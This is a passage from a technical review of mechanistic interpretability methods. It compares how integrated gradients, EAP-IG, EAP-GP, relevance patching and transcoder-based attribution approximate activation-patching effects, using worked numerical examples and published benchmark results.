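Suppose a single activation moves from its base-run value a to its source-run value a + δ, while the prompt and all earlier activations stay as they are in the base run. Write g(t) = M(a + tδ) for the metric after a fraction t of the move. By the chain rule, g′(t) = ∇M(a + tδ) · δ, and the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt = g(1) − g(0) = M(a + δ) − M(a) = Δ

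This equals the activation-patching effect exactly. The argument doesn't require a nearly linear response, so it covers the curve of the neuron's own function, the product inside a gated neuron, and the nonlinear steps in every later layer. It also works for a vector, such as an attention head's output, if all its coordinates move together.

In practice, an average over n gradients replaces the integral. The researcher divides the path into n equal steps and takes one gradient per step, at its start, its end or its middle. With one step, the start-point rule is ordinary attribution patching. For the SiLU neuron that goes from −4 to 2, whose output rises by 1.83, the three rules give:

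| Steps | Gradient at start of each step | Gradient at end of each step | Gradient at middle of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.32 | 6.54 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 3.49 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.53 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 2.18 | 1.83 |

With ten steps, both end-point rules are still off by 19%, while the midpoint rule is within 0.1%. A single midpoint step fails because it uses only the gradient at −1, where the curve is still nearly flat. Two midpoint steps come within 5%.

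Averaging gradients along a path also works for products. If an earlier component changes both inputs of the gated neuron in the previous example, the true change is 5.29. Averaging with five midpoint steps gives 5.22, while attribution patching gives −0.24.

### The error from too few steps

The error of the start-point rule is approximately

error ≈ [g′(1) − g′(0)] / (2n)

and the error of the end-point rule has the same size and the opposite sign. In the SiLU example this is 3.43/n, so getting within 1% of the true effect would take about 190 steps. The midpoint error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps cuts it to about a quarter.

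If the response is quadratic, g′ is a straight line, so its average along the path equals its value at the midpoint, and a single gradient taken there gives the exact change. For example, when the pure product goes from 1 × 1 to 3 × 3, the gradient at (2, 2) gives 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8, the true change. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a more general version for replacing a whole residual-stream vector. Multiplying the midpoint gradient by the patch difference leaves an error of third order in the patch difference, compared with second order for attribution patching.

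Published formulas nevertheless tend to use end points. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) takes ten gradients at equally spaced points that include the source-run value but not the base-run value. Arora and colleagues also use ten steps, but their formula includes the base-run value and not the source-run value. Both papers describe the method as integrated gradients, yet on the SiLU neuron the first formula gives 2.18 and the second gives 1.49, ignoring differences in sign convention. Using midpoints instead would require no additional passes.

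Zhang and Wang measured how accurate averaging gradients over ten steps is for attention heads, moving one head at a time. The errors below are for the five heads with the largest true effects and are given as a share of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 3.3% |
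| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 35.7% | 24.6% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 63.9% |

Averaging always reduced the error, but an error of at least 17% remained on six of the nine pairs. Too few steps can't easily explain this. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, the error was 18.5% with 35 steps, no better than with ten, although the extra steps should considerably improve any of the three rules. On the three factual tasks, a method that adds second-order terms along the same path came within 0.5 percentage points of integrated gradients. When two numerical schemes give similar results that differ from activation patching, the remaining gap probably comes from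 something other than the integration, such as reduced numerical precision or a mismatch between the path and the patch. The greater-than task in GPT-2 small may be an exception, because the two schemes differed there by almost ten percentage points.

### The cost of the exact version

Moving one head at a time takes a forward and a backward pass for every step and every head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps take 10,240 pairs of passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that one task would take about 25 GPU-days. Scoring all 458,752 of the model's MLP neurons at the same rate per component would take about 30 GPU-years.

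Activation patching gives the same quantity with one forward pass per head, no backward pass and no error from using a finite number of steps. The exact version of integrated gradients is therefore useful for understanding where errors come from, or for testing approximations that need less computation, but not as a replacement for patching. A method can save computation only by scoring many components in the same run, and those components then change at the same time.

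### Interpolating activations

Marks and colleagues interpolate activations directly. Writing y for a node's activation, their score has the form

score = (y_source − y_base) · average of ∂M/∂y, with y set to values between y_base and y_source

Arora and colleagues use the same method for MLP neurons. As written, the formula moves one node and gives its exact patching effect. But Marks and colleagues note that nodes can share a run if none feeds into another, so the number of runs grows only with the number of steps and the depth of the model. All the neurons in one layer can share the same ten runs.

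Nodes moved together in one run can interact in later layers, even if none feeds into another. The scores of all the nodes at a site then add up to the effect of patching the whole site, and each node's score is its share of that effect. That share equals the effect of patching the node alone if the later layers are linear, but not in general.

The three heads from an earlier example show how large the difference can be. Each head raises a later SiLU neuron's pre-activation by 2, and together they move it from −4 to 2. Suppose the heads are in the same layer and the metric is the neuron's output.

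| | Neuron switches on (−4 → 2) | Neuron switches off (2 → −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch one head | −0.17 | −1.76 |
| Patch all three heads | +1.83 | −1.83 |
| Attribution patching, per head | −0.11 | −2.18 |
| Integrated gradients, one head moves | −0.17 | −1.76 |
| Integrated gradients, all three move, per head | +0.61 | −0.61 |

When all three heads move, the scores satisfy completeness, since 3 × 0.61 = 1.83. But they estimate the effect of patching one head less accurately than attribution patching does in both directions, and they have the wrong sign when the neuron switches on. More steps wouldn't help, because 0.61 is already the limit as the number of steps grows.

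The joint version can still be useful. A researcher deciding which heads to keep in a circuit may prefer +0.61 to −0.17, because switching the neuron on takes all three heads. But the score has the same size in both columns, while the effect of patching one head differs by a factor of ten. The joint version therefore can't distinguish heads that can each change the output considerably alone from heads that matter only together.

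Some evidence suggests that the difference is often small in practice. Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact isolated effects for features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few interpretable directions. On 30 subject-verb agreement prompts, attribution patching was mostly accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there. These sites have the most layers after them, and Nanda also expected attribution patching to fail there. The results are presented as scatter plots without error figures, so they show a clear improvement but not how much error remains.

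### Interpolating inputs

The other approach is to blend the token embeddings of the two prompts, run the whole model on each blend, and compute the gradients at every node with one backward pass per blend. With n steps, this takes n forward and n backward passes, regardless of the number of nodes and edges.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* proposed a way to get scores for internal nodes from this path, called conductance. In the simplified form that Arora and colleagues give,

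conductance of y = Σₖ ∂M(xₖ)/∂y · [y(xₖ) − y(xₖ₋₁)]

where xₖ is the blended input at step k. Each gradient multiplies the amount by which y actually moved in that step. Conductance measures how much of the change in the metric passes through y when the whole prompt changes. If the nodes together carry all the information from the input to the output, as the residual-stream vectors at all positions of one layer do, their scores add up to the full difference between the two runs. The neurons of one MLP layer don't have this property, because the residual stream bypasses them.

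Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, developed a very similar method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They wanted to avoid zero gradients, such as those of a KL divergence at the base run, and blended inputs give gradients that are not zero. For a node, the score is

EAP-IG score of y = (y_source − y_base) · (1/n) · Σₖ ∂M(xₖ)/∂y

For an edge, the difference is the change in the earlier node's output, and the gradient is the one at the later node's input.

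Unlike conductance, EAP-IG averages the gradients and then multiplies by the total change in y. Arora and colleagues call this a misspecified path integral, though a reasonable approximation if y changes at a roughly constant rate, which it doesn't in neurons that switch on or off. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input goes steadily from −4 to 2, and the metric is the square of the neuron's output. The output rises from 0 to 2 and the metric from 0 to 4. The gradient of the metric with respect to the output is zero for the first two thirds of the path and then rises to 4, so its average is 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies this by 2 and gets 1.33, a third of the true effect. Conductance gives no weight to the part of the path where the output doesn't change, and converges to 4.

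This error remains with any number of steps and occurs even with only one neuron. It also means EAP-IG scores don't satisfy completeness in general.

| Version | What moves | What the score converges to | Do the scores add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One activation alone | That activation | Its isolated effect | Not in general |
| Interpolated activations, shared runs | All nodes at one site | A share of the site's joint effect | Yes, to the site's joint effect |
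| Conductance | The input and everything after it | A share of the effect of changing the prompt | Yes, for nodes that carry all the information |
| EAP-IG | The input and everything after it | An approximation to conductance | Not in general |

For conductance, a researcher can check for too few steps without any extra model runs, because the metric's values in the two original runs already give the correct total for the scores. Even if the total is correct, individual scores may not match the results of activation patching.

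Papers also differ in what they mean by EAP-IG. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* describes blending inputs, Zhang and Wang describe interpolating all source activations at once, and *EAP-GP* gives a formula that blends the activation at the start of an edge. With one step, EAP-IG doesn't reduce to attribution patching. Arora and colleagues note that the benchmark version then takes its gradient at the source input instead of the base input. In that benchmark's results for Llama 3.1, edge attribution patching found circuits closer to the full model (an average distance of 0.08) than EAP-IG did with interpolated inputs (0.10) or interpolated activations (0.16).

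### Bending the path away from flat regions

*EAP-GP* reports that, for one edge on the indirect-object task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of a straight path, so almost all of the score came from the middle. The paper treats this as a source of error and proposes a path that avoids flat regions.

If the gradient is zero over part of a path, the metric doesn't change there, so that part correctly contributes zero to the integral. Flat regions can cause errors when a method uses only a few steps, because most of the gradients may then come from the flat parts, but taking more steps or using midpoints would fix that.

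The algorithm builds its path as follows:

1. Start at the base-run activation.
2. Compute the squared distance between the model's output at the current activation and its output with the source-run activation in place.
3. Take the gradient of this distance, divide it by its own length, and move the activation by that amount in the opposite direction.
4. Repeat for k steps.
5. Average the gradient of the loss over the points on the path, and multiply by the original difference between the two activations.

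The last step multiplies the average gradient by the full input difference, whereas a true path integral would multiply each gradient by the movement at that point. If the path avoids flat regions, the average contains too many steep gradients, and the method overestimates the change in output instead of underestimating it. Suppose a method sampled the SiLU neuron only between −1 and 2, skipping the flat stretch from −4 to −1. The average slope would be 0.68, and multiplying it by the full difference of 6 would give 4.06, more than twice the true change of 1.83.

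The circuits did improve. *EAP-GP* compared three methods on six tasks, with five steps for both path methods. Faithfulness and run times for GPT-2 small, with 97.5% of the edges removed, were:

| Method | Faithfulness, indirect object | Faithfulness, greater-than | Time, indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
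| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The paper's largest reported gain over EAP-IG is 17.7 percentage points, on the indirect-object task. On the greater-than task, which depends much more on MLP neurons, the gain was only 2.2 points, though there was little room for improvement. The results therefore don't show that the method corrects errors at saturated neurons. The paper also doesn't compare its scores with activation patching of single edges.

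The paper varied the number of steps from 3 to 20 on two tasks, and four or five steps were enough to find faithful circuits on both. With more than five, faithfulness sometimes fell, although it should rise if the scores were converging to a correct value. The paper suggests that gradients become small and unstable near the source-run activation, so later steps mostly add noise. It also suggests that selecting edges by absolute score can include harmful ones.

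A more specific explanation is that the update rule divides the gradient by its own length, which makes every step one unit long, whatever the distance to the source-run activation. Five steps can't cover more than five units, and a path that gets within one unit of its target will tend to jump back and forth across it. Additional steps then add more points from this oscillation without making the path finer. Setting the step length to the remaining distance divided by the number of steps left would test this explanation.

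### Variation between prompts and settings

Averaging along a path doesn't reduce the variation between prompt pairs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2025) analyses the variance of EAP-IG, and Zhang and Wang cite it as evidence that results are unstable when prompts and hyperparameters change.

Both kinds of instability are easy to produce at a single neuron. In the SiLU example, sampling one end of each step instead of the other changes the ten-step score from 1.49 to 2.18, which could easily move a neuron across the cutoff for a circuit. Changing the prompts can also change the true effect, because a patch may switch a neuron on in one prompt pair and leave it on in another. An accurate method should then give different scores. To tell real variation from error, a researcher would have to run activation patching on a sample of components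 for the same prompts and compare how much the two sets of scores vary.

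## Do changed backward passes track patching more closely?

Relevance patching takes as much computation as attribution patching but uses different slopes in the backward pass. In its main test, on the indirect-object task, its scores correlated better with activation patching than attribution patching's did in 23 of 24 comparisons, with the largest gains for whole MLP outputs. But the slopes it uses for neurons are exact only when a patch sets a value to zero. When the new value comes from another prompt, relevance patching still misses most of the effect of a neuron that switches on and exaggerates the effect of one that switches off. Another approach replaces the MLPs with simpler parts called transcoders, for which attributions are exact, but those attributions describe the replacement and may not hold for the original model.

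### The rules

Relevance patching adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method for explaining a network's output. LRP divides the output among the inputs of the last layer in proportion to their contributions, then divides each share among the inputs of the layer before, and so on. These shares, known as relevance, should add up to the same total at every layer. *RelP* takes the coefficient ρ by which LRP multiplies each activation and uses it in place of the gradient:

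estimated effect = ρ · δ

A researcher can compute ρ with an ordinary backward pass by treating some quantities as constants. The forward pass doesn't change. Writing const( ) around the frozen quantities, the rules are:

| Operation | Formula that the backward pass differentiates |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | (x − mean of x) / const(scale) |
| GELU | z · const(Φ(z)) |
| SiLU | z · const(σ(z)) |
| Attention | Sum of const(attention weight) · value vector |
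| Product of a and b | ½ab + const(½ab) |
| Linear layer | Unchanged |

(Models with the simpler RMS normalisation don't subtract the mean.) As in GIM, freezing the normalisation scale helps mainly with large patches.

When attention weights are frozen, the gradient passes back through attention only via the value vectors, so queries and keys get no score. *RelP* lists this freezing rule but doesn't apply it in any experiment. Arora and colleagues do apply it, so the two papers tested different methods under the same name.

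### The frozen sigmoid is a secant from zero

Because SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), the frozen factor is

σ(z) = SiLU(z) / z

SiLU(0) is 0, so σ(z) = SiLU(z)/z is the slope of the line from the origin to the neuron's current point on the curve. The same is true of Φ(z) for GELU. Relevance patching replaces the tangent slope with this secant slope, but one end of the secant is at the origin whatever value the neuron has in the source run.

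DeepLIFT, an attribution method that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed in 2017, uses the secant between the neuron's values in the two runs. For the SiLU neuron that moves between −4 and 2, the three slopes give:

| Slope | Switches on (−4 → 2): slope, estimate | Switches off (2 → −4): slope, estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent (attribution patching) | −0.053, −0.32 | 1.091, −6.54 |
| Secant from zero (relevance patching) | 0.018, +0.11 | 0.881, −5.28 |
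| Secant between both values (DeepLIFT) | 0.306, +1.83 | 0.306, −1.83 |
| True change | +1.83 | −1.83 |

When the neuron switches on, the secant from zero gets the sign right but underestimates the change by 94%. When the neuron switches off, its estimate is 2.9 times too large, compared with 3.6 times for the tangent.

The improvement is small because the rule barely changes the slope. The tangent slope and the secant slope from zero differ by z · σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), which is never more than 0.22 in size (for GELU, the limit is 0.24). To get the right answer in this example, the slope would have to rise by 0.36 in one direction and fall by 0.79 in the other.

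The secant from zero is exact if the patch sets the pre-activation to zero. Moving the neuron from 2 to 0 changes its output by −1.76, which matches the relevance-patching estimate, while the tangent gives −2.18. The tangent is more accurate for small patches. Moving the neuron from 2 to 2.1 raises its output by 0.109. The tangent gives 0.109, while the secant from zero gives 0.088, which is 19% too low. Making the patch even smaller doesn't help, because the secant's slope stays at 0.88 when it should be 1.09. Relevance patching therefore lacks the one guarantee of attribution patching, whose relative error shrinks to zero as the patch gets smaller (unless the tangent slope is zero).

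DeepLIFT's slope needs no extra runs, since the base and source runs already contain both values. At the patched neuron, it gives the same result as scoring the post-activation. It could help at later neurons, but it assumes that each one moves all the way to its source-run value, and patching one component usually moves a later neuron only part of the way.

In the earlier example, each of the three heads moves a later SiLU neuron's input by 2, and together they move it between −4 and 2.

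| Effect of one head | Neuron switches on | Neuron switches off |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | −0.17 | −1.76 |
| Attribution patching | −0.11 | −2.18 |
| Relevance patching | +0.04 | −1.76 |
| DeepLIFT | +0.61 | −0.61 |

DeepLIFT gives each head a third of the joint effect, as integrated gradients does when all three heads move together. Relevance patching is exact in the second column only because patching one head happens to move the neuron from 2 to 0.

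### Why the rules halve products

After freezing the sigmoid at s = σ(g), a gated neuron is a product of two linear functions of the layer's input x:

h = s · (w_gate · x) · (w_up · x)

Its gradient with respect to x has one term for each factor:

∂h/∂x = s · (w_up · x) · w_gate + s · (w_gate · x) · w_up

Multiplying the gradient by x turns each term into h, so the total is 2h. Arora and colleagues also derive the doubling from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. If multiplying all inputs by α multiplies the output by αᵏ, then the sum of each input times its gradient is k times the output. For a product of two linear functions, k is 2.

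Without a correction, attribution doubles every time a path goes through a gated layer, so a path through three such layers gets eight times its share. The half rule prevents this by halving the gradient at the multiplication. For the neuron with g = 2 and u = 3, whose output is 5.28, the gate and up inputs then get 2.64 each.

Arora and colleagues use this result to prove, under two restrictions, that relevance patching produces scores that add up to the output (completeness) with a single backward pass.

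One limitation is that the formulas leave out biases, the constants that many networks add to their weighted sums. Suppose the gate input of 2 consists of 1.5 from x and a bias of 0.5. The part of the score that reaches x through the gate is then 1.98 instead of 2.64, and the other 0.66 belongs to the bias. This doesn't matter for Llama 3, the main model in the paper's experiments, because it has no biases, but GPT-2 has them.

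The other restriction matters more for patching. The proof multiplies each coefficient by the activation itself, which amounts to using a baseline of zero. In a patching experiment, researchers multiply the same coefficient by the difference between two runs, and the total need not be right any more. For a pure product a · b:

| Patch to (a, b) | True change | Gradient estimate | Half-rule estimate |
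|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) → (0, 0) | −9 | −18 | −9 |
| (3, 3) → (1, 1) | −8 | −12 | −6 |
| (1, 1) → (3, 3) | +8 | +4 | +2 |
| (3, 3) → (3, 1) | −6 | −6 | −3 |

Like the halving in GIM, the half rule is exact when the patch removes both factors. Between (1, 1) and (3, 3), the true change has size 8, but the half rule gives 6 if the gradient is taken at (3, 3) and 2 if it is taken at (1, 1). If a patch multiplies both factors by the same number, the half rule is closer to the true change than the gradient is only when that number is below one half. If only one factor changes, as in the last row, the gradient is exact and the half rule gives half the true change.

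A product has its own equivalent of DeepLIFT's slope. Multiplying each factor's change by the average of the other factor's two values always gives the right total:

change in ab = (change in a) · (average b) + (change in b) · (average a)

When the gated neuron goes from (−4, 0.1) to (2, 3), this rule combined with the secant slope gives +2.84 for the gate input and +2.45 for the up input. These are the Shapley values, and they add up to the true change of +5.29. At later neurons, the rule shares DeepLIFT's weakness of assuming that both factors reach their source-run values.

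Relevance patching does much worse on this neuron. With the frozen sigmoid and the half rule together, it gives −0.10 when the neuron opens, compared with −0.24 for attribution patching. When the neuron closes, the true change is −5.29, but relevance patching gives −10.48 and attribution patching gives −24.74. The rules reduce the overestimate from 4.7 times the true size to about twice, but they don't help when the neuron is inactive in the base run.

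### Correlations with activation patching

The evidence that relevance patching works better than attribution patching in practice comes mainly from one experiment. *RelP* scored components in eight models on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts and compared the scores with activation patching results. The source prompt in each pair swapped the two names. Each cell below gives the correlation for attribution patching first, then for relevance patching.

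| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.979 → 0.962 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.671 → 0.884 | 0.961 → 0.982 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.461 → 0.965 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.728 → 0.898 | 0.981 → 0.986 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.695 → 0.874 | 0.879 → 0.903 |
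| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.684 → 0.922 | 0.933 → 0.965 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.230 → 0.549 | 0.395 → 0.569 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.942 → 0.956 |

The gains were largest where attribution patching did badly, at MLP outputs and in the residual stream. Results were weakest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model. Its best correlation was 0.622, so the scores accounted for at most 39% of the variance in the true effects.

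A few large effects can dominate these correlations. Suppose ten components have true effects of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0, and an eleventh has an effect of 5. If the estimates are perfect for the first ten and zero for the eleventh, the correlation is −0.31. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer may be such a component. Nanda had already found that attribution patching fails there, and the paper's maps of individual scores show that relevance patching agrees much better with activation patching at that layer. The jump from 0.195 to 0.992 could therefore come largely from better estimates for that one layer.

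A correlation also stays the same if all the scores double, so it can't show whether they have the right size. Zhang and Wang did measure the size of errors, but they left relevance patching out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail.

It isn't clear which rule produces the gains. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gates, so only the rules that freeze the normalisation scale and the factor in GELU changed anything there. *RelP* didn't test them separately. If normalisation were the main problem, attribution patching should work better in the version of GPT-2 small without normalisation, but it doesn't. This points weakly towards the GELU rule. That rule changes each slope by at most 0.24, but it lowers the slope of every active neuron, so the changes could add up across neurons and layers.

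### Evidence on single neurons

*RelP*'s correlations cover whole MLP outputs, so they don't show how well the method scores single neurons. The nearest evidence comes from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which used relevance patching to choose candidate neurons in Pythia-1B before testing them causally. As a check, it also scored the neurons with eight-step integrated gradients on MLP activations. The two methods' top 50 lists shared 44 neurons, and both methods ranked all 18 neurons of the final circuit in their top 35.

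The same study compared two versions of the score, one that multiplies the coefficient by the activation and one that multiplies it by the change in activation between runs. Both ranked the top 50 neurons identically, and they shared 944 of the top 1,024. The choice of baseline would matter this little if the important neurons were nearly inactive in the source run, because the change would then almost equal the activation. In that case, patching would switch the neurons off, and relevance patching is less likely to miss neurons when the patch switches them off.

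*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found much less agreement between relevance patching and EAP-IG in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with an average rank correlation of only 0.36 over attention heads and MLP blocks. This is compatible with the Pythia result, because the Pythia comparison concerns the top-ranked components, while a rank correlation over all components depends heavily on the many that have little effect. EAP-IG scores also don't converge to the effect of patching one component, and a low correlation between two approximations doesn't show which is closer to activation patching.

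### Relevance propagation and leave-one-out effects

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares relevance propagation with an exact measurement other than patching. This measurement, the leave-one-out effect, is the change in the model's output from removing an input token. Like activation patching, it needs a separate forward pass for every candidate.

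They first showed that halving at products makes the scores depend on how a programmer writes the calculation. Take the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24, and divide the relevance equally at each multiplication:

| | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Relevance, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Fall in output when the factor becomes 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

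The function and its gradients are the same in both cases, but the first and third factors swap scores. This problem doesn't arise in a gated neuron once the sigmoid is frozen, because only two factors remain. Attention multiplies the query, the key and the value. If a method halves relevance at both products and attention has no softmax, the value gets half the relevance and the query and key get a quarter each. Computing the key–value product first would give half to the query instead.

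To see whether this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built two small image classifiers with attention but no softmax. The classifiers had the same weights and computed the same function, differing only in the order of multiplication. The correlation between their relevance scores was 0.79 when it should have been 1. Neither set of scores correlated much with the leave-one-out effects (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical scores for the two networks, but its correlation with the leave-one-out effects was −0.37, so a method can be consistent between implementations without being accurate.

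Their other experiment compared two versions of LRP that treat attention weights differently. They tested both on BERT, a 12-layer language model, after training it to classify the sentiment of film reviews. AttnLRP uses a linear approximation to send relevance back through the softmax, and splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product. CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, so all relevance goes through the values.

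| Correlation with leave-one-out effects | Single sentences (SST) | Full reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP (constant attention weights) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Holding attention weights constant helped greatly on single sentences but hardly at all on full reviews. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features, which would make the effect of removing one token less informative. The gains on single sentences came mostly from the middle and later layers.

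A second test removed tokens in order of their scores and recorded how the prediction changed. Here CP-LRP was slightly worse than AttnLRP on single sentences (0.79 against 0.83) and better on full reviews (6.75 against 6.36), the reverse of what the sizes of the gains in correlation would suggest. Whether freezing attention weights helps therefore depends on the test as well as the data.

These results give only indirect evidence about patching. Removing a token is closer to setting its contribution to zero than to replacing it with a value from another prompt, so the test favours slopes that start from zero. Even so, the best correlation was only 0.52. BERT also has no gated neurons.

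### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

Arora and colleagues describe relevance patching as taking ordinary gradients in a replacement model. A replacement model is a version of the network that uses simpler operations and gives the same output on one input. Other researchers have built replacement models by training new parts.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, did this for MLPs. A transcoder is a wide layer of ReLU units, called features, that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input x:

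feature activations: z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

transcoder output: W_dec · z + b_dec

Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, plus a penalty on the feature activations that keeps most of them at zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream.

The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is then

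contribution = (activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

Only the activation depends on the prompt, because the second factor comes from the weights alone. A gradient through an ordinary MLP changes from prompt to prompt because it depends on where every neuron lies on its activation curve. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted the fixed factor because it describes a connection that holds for every input.

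A contribution that goes through an attention head is multiplied by the head's actual attention weight on that prompt, which is held fixed. With attention weights and normalisation scales fixed, each later feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and biases. Because this sum is linear, its gradient gives the exact contribution of every term.

Suppose two earlier features have activations of 2 and 3, and their decoder vectors have dot products of 0.5 and −0.2 with the later feature's encoder vector. They contribute +1.0 and −0.6 to the later feature's pre-activation, which is exactly 0.5 once a bias of 0.1 is added.

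This exactness doesn't extend to every patch, even within the replacement model. Removing the first feature lowers the later feature's pre-activation from 0.5 to −0.5, but ReLU stops the activation at 0, so it falls by only 0.5, half of the first feature's contribution of 1.0. An inactive feature contributes nothing, however strongly another prompt would activate it. Transcoders remove the curvature between features, but missed and inflated neurons remain a problem at each feature's ReLU.

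### From the replacement to the original model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer language model using a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They presented the results as attribution graphs, which show how features contribute to each other and to the output on one prompt.

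According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, this kind of replacement model matches the original's activations exactly on the chosen prompt. It freezes the original attention patterns and normalisation scales, and adds an error term at each layer to correct for the transcoder's inaccuracies.

The exact match is weak evidence of the transcoder's quality. A transcoder that always returned zero would also match, because the error terms would supply the entire MLP output. A better measure is how much of the computation runs through features instead of error terms. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training these transcoders, reports a "replacement score" of about 0.8 on this measure for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its transcoders explain 70–80% of the variance in what they reconstruct.

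Without the error terms and frozen quantities, the match can be much worse. The review reports that when transcoder reconstructions replace the activations completely, the model's top prediction agrees with the original's on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large and varied text dataset. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. But the paper measured agreement on its own task prompts, with a different kind of transcoder, so the figure doesn't show that the replacement would do as well on varied text.

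Even perfect agreement with patching would leave the mechanism uncertain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers judge a transcoder by whether its outputs match the original's, and two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Its example is a graph in which a feature for "Texas" becomes active before the model answers "Austin". The graph establishes this sequence in the replacement model, but the sequence holds for the original only if the replacement is faithful.

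A graph could mispredict the effect of a patch in the original model for two reasons. The method holds the error terms fixed when a feature changes, although the true reconstruction error would probably change too. It also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding this information to the graphs.

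Researchers can check a graph with a perturbation test, in which they strengthen or suppress some of its features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The features come from the transcoder, but the effect occurs in the original model, so a successful test is causal evidence that changing the activations in that direction affects the answer. It doesn't show that the original model computes the answer through the steps in the graph, or that the graph's contributions are the right size.

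Arora and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a graph of neurons scored with relevance patching. The model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied the activations of six groups of neurons, one group at a time, by a number between −4 and 4. Changing five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their supposed roles. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the sixth group, which represented the general idea of a state, didn't change the top answer, although its neurons also had high attribution scores. Because the researchers chose a separate multiplier for each group, the test gives better evidence about what the neurons do than about how large their effects are in an ordinary patching experiment.

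## Can the errors be detected and corrected cheaply?

A second-order correction removes most of the error for a typical attention head or pre-activation. But properly correcting one component takes longer than measuring its exact effect with activation patching, so patching is usually a better use of compute. A researcher can patch only the highest-ranked components, or use some of the patches to estimate an error that many components share. The second option, called Guided-AP, reduced the error for neurons in three large gated models by 11–26% compared with patching only the highest-ranked neurons for the same amount of time.

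### Adding the second-order term

Attribution patching omits the quadratic term ½ δᵀHδ, and Zhang and Wang propose to calculate it and add it back:

corrected estimate = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Writing out the whole matrix H would be impractical, because a vector of 1,024 numbers has over a million second derivatives. The correction only needs the product Hδ, known as a Hessian-vector product, which takes two backward passes:

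1. The first backward pass computes the gradient, and the software keeps a record of how it did so.
2. Multiplying the gradient by δ and adding up gives a single number, the ordinary attribution-patching estimate.
3. The second backward pass differentiates that number with respect to the activation, holding δ constant. The result is Hδ.
4. Multiplying Hδ by δ, adding up and halving gives the correction.

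On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

For large patches, a single correction can make the estimate worse. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and applies the corrected formula at the start of each one, using the gradient and curvature at that point. The error in each step is proportional to the cube of its length, and there are K steps, so the total error is at most

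L‖δ‖³ / (6K²)

where L again limits how fast the curvature changes. Doubling the number of steps therefore reduces the limit to a quarter. The cost is 2K backward passes.

The same quadratic term provides a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score of an estimate as

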